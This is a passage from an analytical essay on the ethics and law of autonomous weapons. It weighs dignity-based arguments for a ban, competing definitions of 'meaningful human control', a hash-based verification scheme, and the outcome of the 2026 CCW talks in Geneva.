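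They concede that their argument might be outweighed if machines greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if a machine could imitate human restraint. Their position is therefore more moderate than Asaro's, which no level of machine performance could overturn.

Saxon denies that an autonomous weapon wrongs the people it kills, but argues that it wrongs the people who would otherwise make the decision. He holds that thinking for oneself about grave matters is part of a dignified life, and that few matters are graver than whether to kill. He argues that as weapons get faster, the people nominally in charge will have no time to notice and stop bad reasoning, and that over the years they will lose the ability to judge. He says an autopilot is different because holding an altitude takes little thought, while deciding to kill means applying values that may conflict. He accepts that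 leaving such decisions to soldiers may sometimes lead to more deaths.

Artillery is less of a problem for Saxon's argument, which doesn't depend on what the victim was owed. But the harm he describes builds up through habit, so a single autonomous strike would cause little of it. Officers could also lose their judgement by approving whatever a program recommends, and Asaro's ban allows such programs as long as a person properly considers each attack. Saxon gives a good reason to worry about automation in war generally, but he doesn't show that banning one kind of weapon would prevent the harm.

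### One soldier, three deaths

Three hypothetical cases involve an enemy soldier sitting in a line of trees with nine others. All ten are lawful targets, and no civilians are nearby. In the first case, a commander learns that about ten soldiers are there and orders a gun crew to fire, and a shell kills the soldier. In the second, a remote pilot watches him on a screen for ten minutes and then kills him with a missile. In the third, the commander sends a drone to search the trees and attack anyone in enemy uniform, and no one on the commander's side sees the soldier before the drone kills him. Each position in the debate implies a judgment about whether each of these deaths violates his dignity.

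| | Shell | Piloted drone | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro | No violation, if the commander considered the lives at stake | No violation, if the pilot had enough time and information | Violation, because no person decided on this attack |
| Scharre; Jenkins and Purves | No violation | No violation | No violation that the shell would not also involve |
| Sparrow | Accepted by custom, though it may make people uneasy | Accepted by custom | Violation, because people see it as contempt |
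| Kahn | Basic respect | Basic respect | Basic respect, but possibly contempt as well |
| Saxon | No violation | No violation | No wrong to the dead man, but a loss for those who gave up the decision |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | The crew can refuse to fire, but can't respond to a man they can't see | The pilot can spare him | Nobody can spare him at the last moment |

Asaro's proposed treaty principle requires a considered human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force", which is not quite a decision about each person. A commander who orders the shelling of ten men among some trees meets this requirement. A commander who knows the same facts but sends in an autonomous drone has made a very similar decision, which makes it difficult for Asaro to object only to the drone. He could reply that the drone selects a man and the shell does not. This would matter if the selection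 called for judgement, for example about whether someone was surrendering. But if all ten men are lawful targets and none is surrendering, it is hard to see why a drone's selection wrongs the dead man more than the chance path of a shell fragment. Asaro's argument is much stronger if the commander sends the drone to roam a whole district for a day, because then nobody has considered any particular group of lives.

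The piloted drone is a difficult case for the critics. They must hold that the pilot's ten minutes of attention gave the soldier nothing he was owed. The law supports them here, since it entitles no combatant to such attention. But they must also hold that a government that orders its machines to kill every enemy soldier in a province shows each soldier as much respect as the pilot showed his target. Many people would find that hard to accept. Their reaction resembles the one behind the rule about corpses, though it doesn't prove the critics wrong.

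The soldier's loss therefore depends on what the autonomous drone replaces. If it replaces the shell, he loses almost nothing, and he could gain if its software can recognise a surrender, which a shell can't. If it replaces the piloted drone, he loses a small chance that someone would look at him and decide not to shoot. That loss is a reason to keep people in control where they already are, but it doesn't show that every killing by an autonomous weapon violates dignity.

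### Should campaigners put dignity first?

Supporters of a ban disagree about how much to rely on this argument. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer urged campaigners to lead with it. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded by showing that those weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, and the campaign against autonomous weapons made the same claim about them. Rosert and Sauer warn that this claim could stop being true as the technology improves. It also implies that using machines to kill soldiers is acceptable, and it might lead only to a rule confining the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the open sea.

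They answer the objection that a victim is just as dead whoever killed him by quoting Asaro's later claim that deaths without a meaningful human decision are "meaningless and arbitrary". They are more concerned about the society that does the killing, which they fear will lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier bears the burden of having killed. They admit that dignity is a vague idea, but argue that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too and the law still manages to apply them. They also expect dignity to appeal to the public, citing polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI.

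The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, also supports a ban and agrees that the weapons offend against dignity. But chemical weapons and others that cause extreme suffering do too, and people disagree about what dignity means. She thinks dignity can serve as a "rallying cry" but should be only one argument among several. She is most convinced by the argument that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters or understand what people are doing, which Rosert and Sauer expect to stop holding.

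Rosert and Sauer have the stronger argument on that point, now that the best language models handle most written dilemmas about the law of war. But Sharkey is right that dignity alone can't justify a ban. A campaign that relied on it would have to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon is so much worse than being killed by a shell. It might also persuade fewer governments than the polls suggest. Baker noticed that China's written submissions to the UN talks raised essentially every standard objection to autonomous weapons except dignity.

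## Can "meaningful human control" be defined, and could anyone check that a ban was kept?

A treaty against autonomous weapons would need a rule that officers can follow and rival governments can check. Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be law, and that even with a precise rule, nobody could tell whether an army was obeying it. Someone could accept everything Asaro says about judgement and dignity and still oppose his treaty on these grounds.

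### Three readings of one phrase

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all support meaningful human control. State X takes this to mean that an informed person must approve each thing the weapon does. State Y thinks it is enough for a person to watch and be able to veto. State Z thinks people exercised their control when they wrote the program.

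Suppose three states each send a drone to look for tanks in a valley. State X's drone sends back a picture and waits for an answer. State Y's drone signals that it will fire in ten seconds unless someone stops it, and State Z's drone just fires. All three governments could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and sincerely claim to be keeping it. Crootof cites an account of the 2014 talks in which an American delegate took a view like State Z's, implying that people would control these weapons because they had programmed them. On that reading, the quadcopters at Bakhmut were under human control, and the treaty would forbid almost nothing.

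It is also unclear whether the person must control the whole weapon, only its selection and attack of targets, or each separate attack. The person could be the general who sets the rules of engagement, the officer who orders an attack or the soldier who carries it out, and each controls something different. The chair of the 2015 talks recorded that several states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear".

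### The catapult problem

ICRAC, the committee Asaro co-founded, tried to be more specific in 2014. It gave diplomats three minimum conditions:

1. The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
2. That person thinks actively about the attack, with time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary, and what else the attack may harm.
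3. Someone can suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre replied in a 2015 paper that Crootof quotes that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since "at least the invention of the catapult". People also cannot call back a stone after throwing it. Most artillery would fail the first and third conditions.

This is a good objection to ICRAC's conditions, but it mostly doesn't apply to the ones Asaro set in 2012, since an artillery commander can have enough time, training and information and be accountable for the decision. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal is close to Asaro's. The main difference is that Asaro wants a considered decision for every use of force, while their proposal could allow a weapon to find its own targets after a well-informed decision to launch it.

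Crootof also collects definitions from the Red Cross and Article 36, a British campaign group. An ordinary artillery strike is a useful test of all five definitions, because few governments would sign a treaty that outlawed artillery.

| Proposal | What it requires | Could an artillery strike pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Asaro, 2012 | Time, training, information and accountability | Yes |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, active thought, a means to abort | No, because nobody can recall a shell |
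| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators | Yes |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, accountability | Doubtful, because of the chance to intervene |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Strict limits on task, target, place and time, with scope to oversee the weapon and switch it off | Mostly, since a shell goes to one place at one time |

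Asaro's allies also disagree with him about the advisory software he favours. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, an ICRAC working paper, require the commander to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". If a program noticed a rifle that the commander had missed, Asaro would let the commander take that into account. Under Gubrud and Altmann's rule, the commander would have to hold fire unless the rifle was visible in the raw picture. The question was still open in 2019, when Asaro's *ICRAC Releases New Report on Meaningful Human Control* announced a paper by two other members, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, on what makes human control over weapons "meaningful".

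Accountability is the hardest of Asaro's four conditions to secure through a definition. Crootof points out that the gap in responsibility would remain if a well-tested weapon, launched by a trained operator on good information, did something unlawful that nobody intended. She would rather make states pay compensation for what she calls "war torts". Asaro's rule would make such cases rarer, because a person would decide on each attack, but it would not create a new crime to charge anyone with.

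### Crootof's limit

Crootof supports the phrase "meaningful human control", but she would reject any definition that put human control first even when this increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. In her example, a strict standard of control could lead a commander to choose a bomber with a crew over a precision-guided munition, although the munition is often safer for both sides. She makes the same point about defensive guns that shoot down a missile before anyone aboard the ship has noticed it, since waiting for a person to decide could get the crew killed.

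Asaro's exemption for missile defences covers automatic guns that shoot down missiles. Gubrud and Altmann propose a narrower exemption, which would allow such a gun only if it protects a place or vehicle with people in it, a person supervises it, and it waits for a human decision whenever there is time for one. Even then, people's lives depend on the gun correctly distinguishing a missile from an airliner.

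In general, though, Asaro can't accept Crootof's limit. If machines proved slightly safer than people at some task, it would require states to read "control" loosely enough to let the machines do it, and he denies that any level of performance could justify letting them. The limit also counts risk to soldiers, so it could rule out even a ten-second pause for thought, because waiting usually puts somebody in a little more danger. Crootof presents the limit as a guide to interpretation, but adopting it would settle the moral dispute in favour of Asaro's critics.

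Crootof largely agrees with Asaro about vagueness. The law already forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" and weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", and both rules are as imprecise as "meaningful human control". They clearly exclude some weapons, and governments argue in good faith about the rest. She thinks states often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its meaning later, which is useful when the technology keeps changing.

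Her own example of landmines is less encouraging. Campaigners said the old rule against indiscriminate weapons already outlawed anti-personnel mines, and the United States answered that "smart" mines, which deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The rule was too vague to settle the dispute. Asaro told the Carnegie Council that the CCW's rules on mines also proved ineffective, so states needed a separate treaty to ban the weapons.

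A treaty could therefore use the phrase "meaningful human control" if it also named some readings that don't count. State Z's reading is easy to exclude, and so is any reading that would accept an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. State Y's reading is harder to exclude, and Asaro left open whether it counts.

### One drone, two settings

Asaro's ban forbids a way of making decisions, so a drone could go from legal to illegal without any change to its parts. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who want a ban, admit that converting a drone to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch." Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armies would refuse, and engineers could upload a different version after the inspectors left. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that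 a drone can't attack by itself.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the mounting points under a wing. But Altmann doesn't expect the around 40 countries that already own such drones to give them up. Asaro's treaty would allow remote control, which makes it easier for countries to sign but makes compliance harder to check.

Cheating would also give an army a military advantage, because an autonomous weapon can react in a fraction of a second, while a remote pilot has to wait for the radio signal and then think. If an army kept the treaty and its enemy didn't, it could lose its drones before they had fired. A government that fears this has a reason to cheat first.

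In 2012 Asaro answered this objection in one sentence, writing that all arms control treaties are hard to implement and that this one "should not prove exceptionally more or less difficult than others". By 2020 he had conceded more, telling the Carnegie Council that nuclear weapons need large industrial sites and their tests show up on seismographs, while autonomous weapons are small and a few lines of code can change them. He thought verification was harder but possible, and left it largely to states to decide whether they needed it. He suggested that a treaty could require each state to demonstrate how people control its weapons, which would avoid a technical definition of autonomy, and that other states could punish the use of autonomous weapons, as they do with chemical weapons.

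### Can stigma do the work?

Asaro's main precedents, the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, rely largely on stigma, which depends on someone discovering violations. A deminer can dig up a mine and photograph it, and states can count the mines in a warehouse. Gubrud and Altmann note that a network of non-governmental organisations, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, became the treaties' unofficial inspectorate. It would have much less evidence to use in monitoring a ban on autonomous weapons, because a soldier killed by a drone looks the same whether or not the drone was operating autonomously. Chemical weapons are also a poor comparison, because they leave traces in soil and blood.

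Investigators would sometimes find evidence. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia came from a drone that flew with no link to its operators, so nobody can claim that a remote pilot was steering it at the end. Stigma could work against weapons like that and the companies that advertise them, but it would work badly against a drone with both a radio and an autonomous mode.

States keep some weapons bans without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann mention those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays can't detect. But armies lost little by giving up these weapons, whereas autonomy is expected to give them an advantage in the kind of war that governments now fear.

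In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Lithuania also left the one on cluster munitions. This counts against Asaro's use of these treaties as a precedent, since stigma didn't keep these governments in the treaties once they felt threatened. But they left openly, which suggests that they took the landmine treaty seriously while they were in it. Minefields are hard to lay in secret, whereas a frightened government that had signed Asaro's treaty could remain a member and secretly prepare the software for autonomous weapons.

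### Checking afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann's answer is to give up on inspecting what a drone could do and to check later who made the decision in a particular attack. Their scheme, from the 2013 paper and Altmann's update, works like this:

1. The operator and the commander each have a personal code, perhaps held in a physical key, and the weapon won't work without them.
2. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command, from just before the choice of target until just after the order to fire. The drone separately records when it fired. The army keeps both records.
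3. Software turns each record into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
4. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time. The control station also sends this information to a second glass box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes, which tell them nothing about the army's tactics.
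6. Months later, when the record no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask to see it. They compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

If an officer edited the video so that the operator seemed to study the target for twenty seconds instead of two, the hashes would not match. The inspectors could choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as an attack with a reaction too fast for a human, or one in which a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators for.

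Random checks could be quite effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army carries out 10,000 recorded drone attacks, 100 of them autonomous, and inspectors examine 200 at random. They have about an 87% chance of picking at least one autonomous attack. But they must also recognise it as autonomous, and they can only pick from attacks that the army has recorded.

The scheme couldn't detect a drone that the army never registered. In a companion piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann rely on inspections and national intelligence to expose any secret programme big enough to matter. They also expect the necessary testing to be hard to hide. That was reasonable in 2013, but engineers now develop autonomy as an extra feature on ordinary remote-controlled drones, which makes a secret programme easy to disguise.

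A matching hash also proves only that nobody changed the record after the glass box stored its hash, not that the recorded scene was genuine. A soldier could sit with both hands on the controls while the software chose the targets, and Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. The vagueness of the standard also makes compliance hard to check. The video would show that an operator took two seconds, and a treaty could set a minimum time, but no recording can show whether the operator was thinking.

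Jamming is probably the most serious difficulty. The scheme needs a working link around the moment of attack, and a drone that destroys itself has to send its data home first. If a pilot lawfully chooses a tank and the enemy then cuts the link, the record will be incomplete. An army that had let the drone choose could blame a similar gap on jamming. Inspectors could treat every gap as a violation, which would fit Asaro's idea that states must demonstrate control, but this would also punish armies that had complied and been jammed.

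Altmann says that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves. He calls the scheme's added cost negligible compared with that of the weapons, which is more plausible for a large drone than for a cheap, single-use quadcopter. The scheme would help an honest government answer a false accusation and would make cheating riskier. But it falls well short of guaranteeing that a rival has no autonomous weapons ready, and a government would want that guarantee before giving up its own.

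### The talks in Geneva

In 2023 CCW members asked a group of government experts to draft, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced successive drafts. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

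The experts adopted their report on 4 September, and the lawyer Aurel Sari examines its description of the weapons in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The description covers any combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari warns that a test of capability reaches very far, since a sensor might count as part of a weapon system just because it could feed data to one. The test would help a ban by covering a drone with an autonomous mode even when that mode is switched off, but inspectors still couldn't prove that a drone lacked such a mode.

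The language on control became weaker. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

The CCW's Review Conference took up that question in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by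 half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and left out "prohibitions and restrictions".

The conference closed on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028, but no commitment that it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

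The outcome is only weak evidence that the concept is too vague for law. States had agreed on a description of the weapons in September, and by Løvold's account Russia objected in November to negotiating any prohibitions at all. Verification may matter more if real negotiations begin. Altmann noted in 2024 that the debate had hardly addressed it, and recalled that doubts about checking compliance were prominent when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

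Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Asaro had raised that possibility with the Carnegie Council, noting that any one state can block the CCW and that the landmine and cluster-munition treaties both came from talks outside it. But he called it "an open question" whether a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would really regulate the technology.
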